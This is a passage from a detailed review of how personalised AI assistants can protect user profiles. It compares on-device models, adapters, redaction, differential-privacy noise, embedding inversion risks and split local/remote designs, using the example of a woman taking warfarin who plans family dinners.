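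Phones are slower. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a OnePlus 15, the median wait for the first word was 36.9 seconds with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and longer with the 4-billion-parameter model. The system also spent about nine seconds planning its search and another nine writing the answer, so a question took close to a minute. At the measured 2.85 watts, each question uses about 160 joules. A 5,000 mAh phone battery holds roughly 69,000 joules, enough for more than 400 questions, so for occasional use the wait is a bigger problem than the battery. Jiang and colleagues chose conservative settings, and new chips should shorten the wait. In *The Pixel 11 series*, Google advertises on-device AI tasks that run up to 3.5 times faster.

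Most of that minute is spent reading the retrieved passages, so a profile of short facts saves time as well as protecting privacy. The prompt for the woman's dinners has about 60 tokens, including the five records. Cheng and Lai's main processor read 43 tokens a second, so it would read the prompt in about a second and a half. Writing a 400-token menu would then take 49 seconds on the main processor or 28 on the NPU, but she could start reading Monday's dinner at once.

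Retrieval can partly make up for a small model's lack of knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Jiang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model with retrieved passages answered 66.7% correctly, against 40.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model without retrieval. On TriviaQA, another such set, the small model scored 50.0% and the large one 51.5%. The retrieved passages in these tests often contain the answer. The woman's records contain constraints but no recipes, so the small model has to know how much vitamin K is in kale. On personalised questions, covered in a later section, a small local model with the profile mostly scored below a larger remote model without it.

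### Training an adapter instead of retrieving

A device could also learn from the profile in advance, by training an adapter. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, $A$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training sets only 65,536 numbers. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity.

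Salemi and Zamani, whose average results are in the first section, trained a separate adapter for each test user on each LaMP task. They used FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and retrieval added four records to the prompt. The table gives their results for adapters of rank 64.

| Task and metric | No profile | Adapter | BM25 retrieval | Best retriever per question | That retriever and adapter |
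|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Star ratings (mean error, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| Email subjects (ROUGE-1) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
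| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The much larger average gain from retrieval comes from the version that picks a retriever for each question. Plain BM25 did less well, and on paper titles and tweets it was slightly worse than using no profile, but it clearly beat the adapter on citations, film tags and emails. The adapter gained most on emails, and Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails are private, so the model had not seen them in its original training.

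Adapters tended to help more as a user's profile grew, while retrieval tended to help less, probably because a search through more records picks the wrong ones more often. The woman has only eight records, so retrieval suits her much better than an adapter.

"Privacy-preserving" in the paper's title means private from other users, not from the provider. The researchers trained the adapters on data-centre graphics processors, with all the profiles in one place. A company that copied this set-up would hold every customer's documents and an adapter made from them. It would also need a lot of storage, since the experiment's 37,560 adapters took up about 18 TB.

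OPPU (One PEFT Per User), the method in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, aims to let each user own her personalised model. The developer trains the shared model on the tasks with data from other people. Each user then receives that model and trains a personal adapter on her own history. She can use the adapter alone, or combine it with retrieved records or a written summary of her profile. Retrieval would reveal her history to a model run by someone else, so the paper recommends the adapter alone to people who put privacy first.

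The researchers tested OPPU with Llama-2-7B on the 100 users with the longest histories in each task, and the adapters did far better than in Salemi and Zamani's experiment. On film tags, accuracy was 0.478 without a profile, 0.600 with the adapter, 0.622 with four retrieved records and 0.645 with both. The adapter alone beat four retrieved records on two of the seven tasks, star ratings and paper titles. It was also steadier when the researchers left only the 100 least relevant records in each history. On citations, the model then scored 0.626 with one retrieved record, below its 0.659 without a profile, but stayed at 0.683 with the adapter.

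Longer histories explain part of the difference between the two studies. The star-rating users had written 960 reviews on average, compared with 185 for users in Salemi and Zamani's data. But the film-tag users had only about 56 records each and still gained a lot, so the preliminary training on other people's data may also have helped.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* reports that OPPU needs about 20 seconds of training per user. Its own system skips this step and generates an adapter from the profile in 0.57 seconds, after a one-off training run of about seven and a half hours. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on the classification tasks was 0.505 without a profile, 0.507 with two retrieved records, 0.568 with OPPU and 0.580 with the new system. When the researchers shuffled the profiles in a test on unusual users, accuracy fell from 0.581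 to 0.535, close to the unpersonalised model's 0.532, so the gain came from the profile.

Running this system privately would strain a phone, because its 4-billion-parameter encoder and 7-billion-parameter model together take 5.5 GB at 4 bits, before counting the network that generates the adapter. According to the paper, someone might also be able to recover sensitive facts from an adapter, so a device should protect the adapter as carefully as the records.

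These tests mostly measure how well an adapter imitates a user's habits, so they don't show whether it can reliably store a single fact like the warfarin, and the woman could not open the adapter to check. Deletion is also harder. She can remove the note about her divorce from a list in a second, but an adapter trained on that note has to be retrained without it. An assistant could use an adapter for how she likes her recipes written and keep her medicines as records.

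### What local storage does not protect against

Local storage protects the profile from the provider, but not from other people who can get into the device. Jiang and colleagues warn that any system that builds a detailed picture of its user is a risk if someone compromises the device, and recommend encryption and access controls. Without an assistant, the warfarin might appear only in a pharmacy's email, the divorce in a letter and the job hunt in a folder of applications, whereas the profile puts all three in one short list.

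Modern phones encrypt their storage, so a thief usually gets little from a locked phone, but a thief who takes an unlocked one can ask the assistant what it knows about the owner. The app can prevent this by asking for a fingerprint before it opens the profile. Encryption should cover the profile's vectors as well as its text, because anyone with the same encoder can test whether a record's vector is close to the vector for "divorce".

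Malware is a greater danger on a laptop than on a phone. Phones generally stop one app from reading another's files, while a program on a laptop can usually read anything its user can, including notes that an assistant stores in plain text. Encryption doesn't help against malware that controls the whole device, because the malware can read the notes as the app decrypts them.

When people share a device, the assistant can reveal private information from the profile without any attack. If one of the woman's children borrows her phone to ask what's for dinner on Friday, the assistant might explain that it planned a smaller meal because of the separation. Separate accounts solve this on a laptop, and a phone app could have a guest mode that ignores the profile.

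If the phone backs up its apps' data to a cloud service every night, the profile ends up on a company's servers, possibly without the user noticing. Whether the company can read it depends on who holds the encryption key. Developers can exclude the profile from backups, but then a user who loses her phone also loses her profile. A better solution is to encrypt the backup with a key that only she has. Developers should also check that crash reports and usage statistics don't contain text from prompts.

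Web searches are the hardest to prevent, because a small model contains less information and has to look up more. To find out which cheeses contain vitamin K, the assistant might send a search company the words "vegetarian dinners warfarin cheese Leeds". A developer can avoid many of these searches by storing reference material on the device, as *MAM-AI* does with its medical passages. A meal planner could come with a few thousand recipes and a table of foods high in vitamin K, and search them offline. If the assistant also orders the groceries, the supermarket will still learn what she eats and where she lives.

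## Sending less of the profile, or a disguised version

A model on the woman's phone keeps her records private, but the strongest models still run on providers' servers. If she wants one of those to plan her dinners, her phone can send fewer records or change them first. The table lists six ways to do this, ordered by how much they change the text. The later methods are more elaborate but not necessarily safer.

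| Method | What the provider receives | What it can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave records out | Records 1 to 5 as she stored them | Her medication, her city and her family |
| Redact identifiers | Records 1 to 5 with Leeds masked | Her medication and her family |
| Abstract details | "Vegetarian, steady vitamin K, one adult and two children, low budget, no mushrooms" | Probably her medication, and perhaps that she is a single parent |
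| Rewrite the question | "What are some cheap vegetarian dinners with steady vitamin K for an adult and two children?" | Probably that someone takes warfarin, but not who |
| Add noise | Partly random facts, such as "Southern Europe" for Leeds | Little if the noise is strong, but the menu may follow false facts |
| Send vectors | Lists of numbers | Possibly the original sentences |

### Choosing the smallest useful set of records

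ENOUGH, the method with which Liu and colleagues beat PURPLE and plain Contriever, can stop adding records at any point. It aims at what they call a minimal sufficient profile:

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S}\ c(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(S) \ge U_{\max} - \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is an ordered list of records, and its cost $c(S)$ is proportional to the number of tokens it adds to the prompt. $U(S)$ measures how useful the list is, $U_{\max}$ is the best score that any list from the same candidates can reach, and $\epsilon$ is the loss of usefulness the developer will accept. The formula gives the shortest list that scores within $\epsilon$ of $U_{\max}$. Suppose the woman's first five records scored 1.00 for the dinner question, the first four scored 0.97, and every shorter list scored below 0.95. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the formula would give the list of four, which leaves out the mushrooms.

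Like PURPLE, ENOUGH scores records by the probability that the answering model assigns to what the user actually wrote. Liu and colleagues added a bonus when the user's own records helped more than similar records from other people, so a record that would help anyone scores lower.

With 20 candidates, there are more than 670 billion ordered lists of ten records, too many to test. Liu and colleagues trained a small program, the *controller*, on a sample of them. It starts with an empty list. At each step it scores every remaining record and the option to stop, and takes whichever scores highest. The answering model runs only once, after the controller stops. If the controller runs on the phone, the provider sees only the final list.

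ENOUGH also came first with a second answering model, but its margins were small. On citations, for example, it reached 68.6% accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B, against 67.1% for the next best method. Its lists were much shorter, averaging 510 tokens, compared with 905 for PURPLE and 931 for the five records that Contriever ranked closest to the question. Without the penalty for length, the lists grew to 741 tokens and quality hardly changed.

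Liu and colleagues also varied the length of a plain Contriever profile:

| Records sent | Quality index | Tokens added | Answers worse than with no profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

One record gave more than half the gain that five gave, and three gave about 90%. A user could therefore withhold much of what assistants normally send and lose little of the gain.

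Liu and colleagues designed ENOUGH for quality and cost, however, and its cost term counts tokens rather than measuring disclosure. The warfarin record is the longest of the woman's eight, at 12 words, so ENOUGH would penalise it about twice as heavily as the divorce record and four times as heavily as the mushroom record. A version built for privacy could replace the token count with a penalty that the user sets for each record, high for the divorce and close to zero for the mushrooms.

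Another of their tests measured how much of the benefit was personal. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the real text by 0.041 per token on average. Other people's records on similar subjects raised it by 0.024, so more than half of the gain did not depend on whose records they were. The rest came from information specific to the user, which could also help an observer recognise her.

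### Redacting and abstracting

*Redaction* removes a detail or replaces it with a placeholder, and *abstraction* makes it more general, for example by changing "Leeds" to "a city in northern England". Redaction hardly affects the response when the model only has to copy the detail. If the woman asks for a covering letter, her phone can send PHONE_1 instead of her number, and put the number back when the letter arrives.

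*PAAC* (2026) describes a system of this kind. A language model on the user's device suggests what to mask, following a policy the user sets. Ordinary code then replaces those details with placeholders and later restores them from a stored table. The design leans towards masking too much, because an unnecessary placeholder makes the answer only a little worse, while the user can't take back a detail that has reached the provider.

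The warfarin is harder to hide because the model has to take it into account. A redaction tool that looks for names and numbers would catch the phone number but leave the drug. If the tool also masked drug names, record 2 would become "She takes DRUG_1, so she must keep her vitamin K intake steady." The menu would still be safe, but the provider could easily guess the drug, because hospitals give this advice to patients on warfarin and few other people have a reason to follow it. Masking the vitamin K as well would hide her condition, but the model might then suggest a menu that puts her in hospital.

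A looser abstraction might do better. "She likes a similar portion of leafy greens every day" sounds like an ordinary healthy habit. It covers spinach and kale but not soybeans, egg yolks and mature cheeses, so the phone would have to check the finished menu against a stored table of vitamin K contents.

### Searching for the least revealing prompt

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much detail people could remove from their prompts without getting worse answers. This puts a number on data minimisation, which the GDPR requires of developers. Their problem has the same shape as Liu and colleagues', with privacy in place of tokens:

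$$\max_{a}\ \text{Priv}(\tau(x; a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Util} \ge \gamma$$

$x$ is the prompt, $a$ is a list of decisions to keep, abstract or redact each sensitive detail, and $\tau(x; a)$ is the prompt after those changes. Util is the quality of the answer after the software replaces the placeholders with the original details, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable quality.

Each detail can be kept, abstracted or redacted, so a prompt with six details has 729 possible versions. The search first masks each detail alone and marks it as essential if both redacting and abstracting it make the answer unacceptable. It then keeps the essential details and tries the most heavily masked version of the rest. If that fails, it relaxes one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to kept, and continues with the most private version it has not yet tried. It stops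 at the first version that gives an acceptable answer.

A small model decides which of two versions is more private. It matched human labels on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four in five labelers agreed. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was still good enough.

The table gives the results for five of the nine answering models. The open-ended prompts were 315 real chatbot messages, and the exam questions were 218 medical and legal multiple-choice questions.

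| Answering model | Redacted | Abstracted | Kept | Redacted in exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally tolerated more removal, which is useful because the strongest models run on providers' servers, where removal matters most. Part of the difference may arise because the judge compared each answer with the same model's answer to the full prompt, and a very small model's answer may shift with any change to the prompt.

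The 85.7% figure probably would not apply to a user profile. Chat messages contain plenty of incidental detail, most of which a model doesn't need. But retrieval has already dropped the woman's divorce and phone number, so most of the remaining records are needed for the menu.

The search also can't protect anyone directly, because a masked prompt can be evaluated only after the answering model has replied to the unmasked one. With a hosted model, the provider would therefore receive the unmasked prompt. Zhou and colleagues use the search as a benchmark for methods that decide in advance what to mask. They asked the nine models to choose what to mask without searching, and the models mostly left more exposed than the search with GPT-5 had found necessary. The models preferred abstraction even when told that redaction protects more.

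That preference weakens privacy. Zhou and colleagues gave masked prompts to two other language models, which tried to guess the original details. Depending on the dataset, they recovered between 5.6% and 14.9% of the abstracted details and between 2.7% and 7.7% of the redacted ones. These rates are low, but the models were given one message at a time and had to name the exact detail. A provider with a year of someone's requests has far more information, and learning that the woman takes "some kind of blood thinner" would already tell it more than she wants it to know.

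### Rewriting the question or the records

Another approach is to reword a question so that it keeps its subject but is no longer tied to the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the audit of ChatGPT memories, also proposes a tool called Attribution Shield, which warns users what ChatGPT might infer from a question and suggests such a rewording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

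*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that over 94% of the rewritten questions prevent attribution, but the test behind this figure was small and measured only whether rewriting reduced attribution. The researchers took about 36 questions that had led to a memory entry and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewritten version attributed less to the user. It chose the rewritten version in 94.4% of cases when a trained model had done the rewriting, and in all cases when the model had only seen ten examples. A question that attributes less to the user can still reveal something about her. For example, people who ask how to quit cannabis often use it.

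The evidence that rewritten questions get equally useful answers is also limited. ChatGPT's answers to the original and rewritten questions were similar in meaning, and two of the researchers judged that 87% of the trained model's rewrites and 91% of the other model's preserved the answer's usefulness. The rewriting models had 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is too many for most phones.

Rewriting would partly hide whether a question is about the woman herself. A single general question about vegetarian dinners with steady vitamin K might come from a man cooking for his mother. If the same account asks every week, the provider can be almost certain that someone in that household follows the diet. Rewording alone also does little to prevent inference. When Salemi paraphrased users' questions before sending them, an attacker could infer facts such as occupation or religion about as well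 as before, because the clues were in the content.

Software can also rewrite the records, but this fails when the task is to write like the user. *Investigating the Impact of Private Data on RAG based LLM Personalization* (2026), a master's thesis, tested this on LaMP's tweet task with 250 users. Five of each user's tweets went into the prompt, either as written or with demographic clues, cultural references, personal details and informal language neutralised. With the original tweets, the model's output was nearly indistinguishable from what the users had written. With the neutralised ones, judges preferred the model's output in only 13.0% of comparisons on average, although it preserved the meaning 94.8% of the time. The style the model needs to imitate also identifies the user, which is a problem for covering letters and emails but not for tasks such as planning a menu, where the output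 doesn't have to sound like her.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* puts a mathematical limit on how much a randomised output can depend on a secret. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, apply it to user profiles. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The device sends shared facts unchanged and replaces each withheld fact with a category that it draws at random from a public list. If $u$ and $u'$ are two profiles that differ only in withheld facts, then for every possible release $r$

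$$\Pr[M(u) = r] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(u') = r]$$

$M$ is the randomising program and $\epsilon$ is the *privacy budget*, unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in ENOUGH. With a small budget, any release is almost as likely under one secret as under another, so the provider learns little from it. The chance of drawing category $y$ for a withheld fact $v$ is proportional to $\exp(\epsilon_v\, s(v, y)/2)$, where $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_v$ is that fact's share of the budget.

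Suppose the woman withholds Leeds. The public list has 17 world regions, of which Northern Europe scores 0.8 and the others 0.5 in this example, and "unspecified", which always scores 0.2. With $\epsilon_v = 2$, the device sends "Northern Europe" 7.5% of the time, barely more than the 5.6% expected from picking at random among the 18 options. With $\epsilon_v = 20$, it does so 56% of the time, but the guarantee then allows a release to be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely under one secret as under another. That is no real protection, so at large budgets Li and colleagues rely on measured disclosure instead.

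They tested the method on 500 real requests to assistants, with artificial preferences about what to share. The table gives results for profiles in list form, with a total budget of 64 for the two noise methods. The last column ranges from −1 (a judging model always preferred the method's answer to one written with the full profile) to 1 (it always preferred the full-profile answer).

| What the answering model received | Withheld facts disclosed | Shared facts kept | Preference for full-profile answer |
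|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 96.0% | 98.2% | 0 |
| No profile | 0% | 0% | −0.268 |
| Withheld facts deleted, identifiers redacted | 6.6% | 74.0% | −0.031 |
| Noise on each withheld fact separately | 22.1% | 98.2% | 0.020 |
| Noise on related facts together | 14.9% | 89.0% | 0.036 |

Across all the budgets tested, the method in the last row disclosed at most 35% of withheld facts and kept 89% of shared ones. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of shared facts when they disclosed 35% or less of the withheld facts. Deleting the withheld facts and redacting identifiers disclosed less than noise did, but also lost more of the shared facts. The judge preferred answers written without any profile, so its scores in the last column show very little about how well the answers suited the user.

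The method in the last row also has a safeguard that could matter for the warfarin. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user withholds his internships in cultural projects but shares his job as a cultural project manager. Because the job hints at the internships, the device replaces it with "Managers". By the same logic, a device that withholds "warfarin" should also withhold "steady vitamin K". But the model that checks for such links is given only the kinds of fact, such as "occupation" and "work history", and not the withheld values. "Diet" and "medication" are only loosely related for most people, so the model could easily miss a link that depends on one particular drug.

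Li and colleagues' public lists cover facts such as age, marital status, occupation and location, but not medicines, so the device would delete the warfarin. Deleting it is better than replacing it with a random medicine, which could produce a menu for the wrong condition. Random replacements are safer for facts that have little effect on the answer.

Repeated releases also weaken the protection. If the device draws fresh noise with a privacy budget of 2 each time it requests a weekly menu, the total reaches 104 after a year, because the provider can compare the releases. The device should therefore draw the noise once, save the noisy result and reuse it.

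### Sending vectors instead of text

Converting text to a vector does not reliably disguise it, even though no person can read 1,536 numbers. In 2023, researchers built an attack called vec2text that recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. One model generates a text from the vector. A second model embeds that text, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the text, repeating this several times.

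Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the attack on newer encoders and tested it on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts it recovered word for word, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
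| Health questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |

The woman's warfarin record has 65 characters, about the right length for this attack. The health figure may be high because many of the prompts follow set phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure how often the attack recovered the sensitive part. But an inexact reconstruction can be just as revealing. For example, "he takes warfarin and should keep vitamin K steady" fails the exact test but still discloses the condition.

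The attacker needs no stolen user data. Elaasar and Lopes trained on public web passages, and the OpenAI version took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which any provider could afford. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes methods that need even fewer resources. One of them, Zero2Text, has an ordinary language model write candidate sentences and keeps those whose vectors best match the target. It therefore needs only the ability to query the encoder, with no examples of texts paired with their vectors.

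Chat interfaces accept text, so a provider would have to build a special service to answer from vectors. One design has the device run the model's first layers and send the intermediate vectors to the server. According to *What Does the Server See?* (2026), a server that has the model's weights can reconstruct the user's entire input from these vectors. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the first two layers secret from the server, but a simple attack still recovered about 59% of the tokens. That experiment used only about 1,100 examples, and its results varied by around ten points between runs.

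### The case against disguised profiles

Salemi's 2026 paper rejects disguised profiles, whether as text or as vectors. It argues that providers can partly or fully reconstruct the original, and that even where they can't, a disguised profile good enough to personalise one answer can personalise others. The provider could keep it and use it with new questions at any time, without the user's involvement, which the paper calls "effectively equivalent to revealing the original profile". The paper did not test this argument, as none of the methods in its experiments sends the provider a disguised profile.

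The argument about reconstruction is strong for vectors but weak for redaction. No attack can recover a phone number from the placeholder PHONE_1 alone, and the attackers in Zhou and colleagues' study rarely guessed what a placeholder had replaced.

The argument about asking new questions is harder to answer. From "vegetarian, steady vitamin K, one adult and two children, low budget, no mushrooms", a provider could ask its model whether this person is ill, raising children alone or short of money. The model would probably be right each time, although the phone has removed the drug, the city and the sum. The woman could give away less by asking for "dinners for three", which hides that she is the only adult, but the model might then suggest dishes too spicy for children.

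But the provider learns less from the disguised extract than from the whole profile. It can't find out about the job hunt or the phone number, because nothing in the extract bears on them. If a few records provide most of the benefit, as they did in Liu and colleagues' tests, then a few abstracted facts per question reveal much less than a stored profile would. This argument is convincing for a single question.

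This protection is weaker over a year of questions from one account, because the extracts add up and the provider can combine inconsistent abstractions to narrow down a fact. If the phone describes the user's food budget as "under 70 pounds" in May and "over 50" in June, the provider knows it to within 20 pounds. As with noise, the remedy is to choose one wording for each fact and always reuse it. This stops the provider from narrowing the fact down, but the number of facts it knows still grows.

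Abstraction therefore works much better for her budget and tastes than for her prescription. To keep the provider from guessing that she takes warfarin, her phone could ask for twenty vegetarian dinners without mentioning vitamin K, then use its own table to pick seven that keep her intake steady.

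## Splitting the work between a local and a remote model

Asking the remote model for twenty dinners and choosing seven on the phone splits the work between them. The large model suggests the meals, and the phone applies the one rule that depends on the woman's medication. Researchers have built more general versions, in which a small model on the user's device handles the records and a large one on the provider's servers does the work that requires a larger model. The table shows how five such designs would handle her request for a week of dinners.

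| Design | What the remote model contributes | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model drafts, local model edits | Most of the words | The question and the edited menu |
| Local model drafts, remote model checks | Corrections | The question and every draft of the menu |
| Remote model plans, local model answers | What to look up, and how to use it | The question |
| Remote model plans with placeholders | The steps of the task | The question and interim results, with private details masked |
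| Remote model solves a disguised problem | A method of solution | A different-looking problem with the same structure |

### How far behind the local model is

Splitting the work is worthwhile only where a local model with the records does clearly worse than a remote one would. On the personal questions of LaMP-QA, the gap is modest. Salemi gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ten retrieved records and compared it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only the question. The small model scored 0.395 and the large one 0.424. With Gemma models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, the scores were 0.535 and 0.546, and the small model did better on arts and entertainment.

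In *SpecSteer*, Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent gap with smaller local models. They gave models of 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters retrieved records, an adapter or both. A 32-billion-parameter model with no profile did better on 22 of 24 measurements, which covered writing tasks from headlines to product reviews. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 40.18 against 39.98 in ROUGE-1 on abstracts. In a later test, an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieved records beat the 32-billion-parameter model without them on five of six measurements. For writing in the user's own manner, the profile may therefore help more than the extra parameters, and a good laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model.

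Model size matters far more when a task needs expert knowledge or many steps. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning ...* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice questions from simulated medical consultations. All the models had access to the patient's records. Local Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters answered 32.1% and 47.5% correctly, and the remote GPT-4o answered 81.8%. In tests of *PAAC*, the placeholder system from the previous section, a local 4-billion-parameter model completed 49.3% of airline customer-service tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 88.7%. Planning the woman's week of dinners depends mostly on her taste, but it also needs some medical knowledge.

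### Editing a remote draft

Salemi's own design, P³, has the remote model write and the local model edit. Before the first word, the phone retrieves ten records and prepares two prompts. The remote model's prompt contains only the question, and the local model's also contains the records. The two models then take turns:

1. The remote model drafts the next ten tokens.
2. For each drafted token $t$ in order, the local model computes the probability $P(t)$ that it would have given that token, and the probability $P(t^{*})$ of its own favourite at that point.
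3. The phone keeps the drafted token if $P(t)/P(t^{*}) \ge \tau$. Salemi set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.05, so a token passes if it is at least one twentieth as likely as the favourite.
4. At the first token that fails, the phone substitutes the favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The phone sends the corrected text back, and the remote model drafts ten more tokens from there.

The exchange stops when the local model accepts or writes the token that ends the answer.

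Suppose the remote model begins the woman's menu with "Monday: roast chicken with carrots, potatoes and gravy", and each word or punctuation mark is one token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Drafted token | Local probability | Local favourite | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.80 | Monday, 0.80 | 1.00 | Keep |
| : | 0.90 | :, 0.90 | 1.00 | Keep |
| roast | 0.06 | lentil, 0.30 | 0.20 | Keep |
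| chicken | 0.002 | squash, 0.40 | 0.005 | Replace with "squash" |
| The other six tokens | – | – | – | Discard |

The phone returns "Monday: roast squash", and the remote model might continue "with spinach and feta". The method works well for her vegetarian diet, because a single word can break that rule. It is less suited to her warfarin, because keeping vitamin K steady depends on the whole week's meals, and no single word in Tuesday's dinner violates that requirement. The lenient threshold can also let through a food she merely dislikes. If the local model gives its most likely ingredient a probability of 0.40, "mushrooms" needs only 0.02 to pass.

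Salemi tried thresholds from 0 to 0.4 and got the best scores at 0.05, but the paper's explanation of this result contradicts its own rule. According to the explanation, a threshold of 0 uses only the local model's tokens, and a high threshold accepts nearly everything from the remote model. Under the rule, a threshold of 0 accepts the entire remote draft, because every ratio is at least 0, and a high threshold accepts only tokens that the local model scores close to its top-scoring token. A developer who followed the explanation to get stronger personalisation would therefore lower the threshold when they needed to raise it.

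### What the editing gains and costs

The table gives P³'s scores on LaMP-QA.

| Arrangement | Qwen, average | Qwen, lifestyle | Gemma, average | Gemma, lifestyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with records (3 or 4 billion parameters) | 0.3952 | 0.4278 | 0.5345 | 0.5765 |
| Remote model, question only (14 or 12 billion) | 0.4241 | 0.4587 | 0.5461 | 0.5954 |
| P³ | 0.4624 | 0.4888 | 0.5867 | 0.6199 |
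| Remote model with records | 0.4923 | 0.5107 | 0.6396 | 0.6722 |

P³ beat the remote model without records by an average of 9.0% with Qwen and 7.4% with Gemma. Only Gemma's lifestyle gain was not statistically significant. Salemi also reports that P³ reached between 90.3% and 95.7% of the score of a remote model that received the records. These percentages overstate how close P³ came to full personalisation, because the remote model reached about 85% of that score with no records. With Qwen, sending the records to the provider raised the average score by 0.068, and P³ achieved 0.038 of that gain, or 56%. With Gemma, it achieved 43% of the gain.

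Two other results make the size of that benefit uncertain. One comes from *speculative decoding*, the technique that P³ adapts. Normally a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which saves time and in theory leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Salemi ran ordinary speculative decoding, without records, as a baseline. With Gemma it scored 0.521, while the large model alone scored 0.546. If the set-up can shift a score by 0.025 where theory predicts no change, P³'s lead of 0.041 is less secure than the significance tests suggest.

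The other is that Qiu and colleagues' LaMP-QA results disagree with Salemi's. Ten retrieved records raised the average score of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 0.007 in Qiu's tests, compared with 0.068 in Salemi's. The reason is unclear, though the two teams may have worded their prompts or graded the answers differently. If Qiu and colleagues are closer to the truth, plain retrieval offers little benefit for P³ to recover.

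The local model wrote 9.2% of the tokens, about 23 in an average answer of 253. It left 62.8% of the drafts unchanged. An answer took 23.6 seconds, including 4.9 for the local model. Using a local model with 0.5 billion parameters reduced the total to 14.2 seconds, but the answers were worse.

Salemi ran both models on data-centre graphics processors, and a phone would be slower. The local model has to read all ten records before it can check anything, and on the phones that Jiang and colleagues tested, reading the retrieved passages took longer than writing the answer. The phone and the server also have to exchange text roughly 30 times for an average answer, if the local model accepts most drafts whole and about five tokens from each of the others. The 23 locally written tokens imply closer to 60 exchanges, so the paper's figures don't quite agree. At a tenth of a second per exchange, a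 mobile connection would add three to six seconds.

### What still reaches the provider

P³ never sends a record, but the remote model needs the corrected text to continue, so the provider receives the answer as it grows, including the words that the local model wrote. In Salemi's example, a user asks how to cope with academic failure, and the local model replaces a generic opening with one that reflects the user's earlier successes and heavy coursework. Both facts come from the profile, and the remote model receives them in the text it continues from.

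The provider also learns from the corrections. Its model drafted "chicken" and received "squash", and after three or four such changes the provider could safely guess that the household is vegetarian. The remote model may pick up the same pattern and stop suggesting meat, which would improve the rest of the menu. Some of P³'s gain in quality could come from this leak.

Salemi's software removes some identifiers before the text goes back. It searches the retrieved records for email addresses, phone numbers, web and IP addresses, US Social Security numbers, credit card numbers and dates of birth, and replaces any that appear in the answer with a marker. The filter could catch the woman's phone number but not Leeds, the warfarin or the divorce, since none of them follows a fixed pattern. P³ can also mask keywords that the user lists, but masking "warfarin" would leave in any advice about eating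 steady portions of greens, which could still suggest the drug.

An answer is still safer to disclose than a disguised profile, because the provider could reuse the profile for other questions. In Salemi's simulated attacks, discussed in a later section, the edited answer revealed little more than the question did.

Most people can't yet use P³ with the assistant they already have. Salemi left out GPT and Gemini because their interfaces did not let a developer generate ten tokens and then continue from an edited draft. The developer would have to send a new user message each time, which Salemi found made the answers inconsistent. An open model on rented servers avoids the problem, but the company that runs the servers then becomes the provider.

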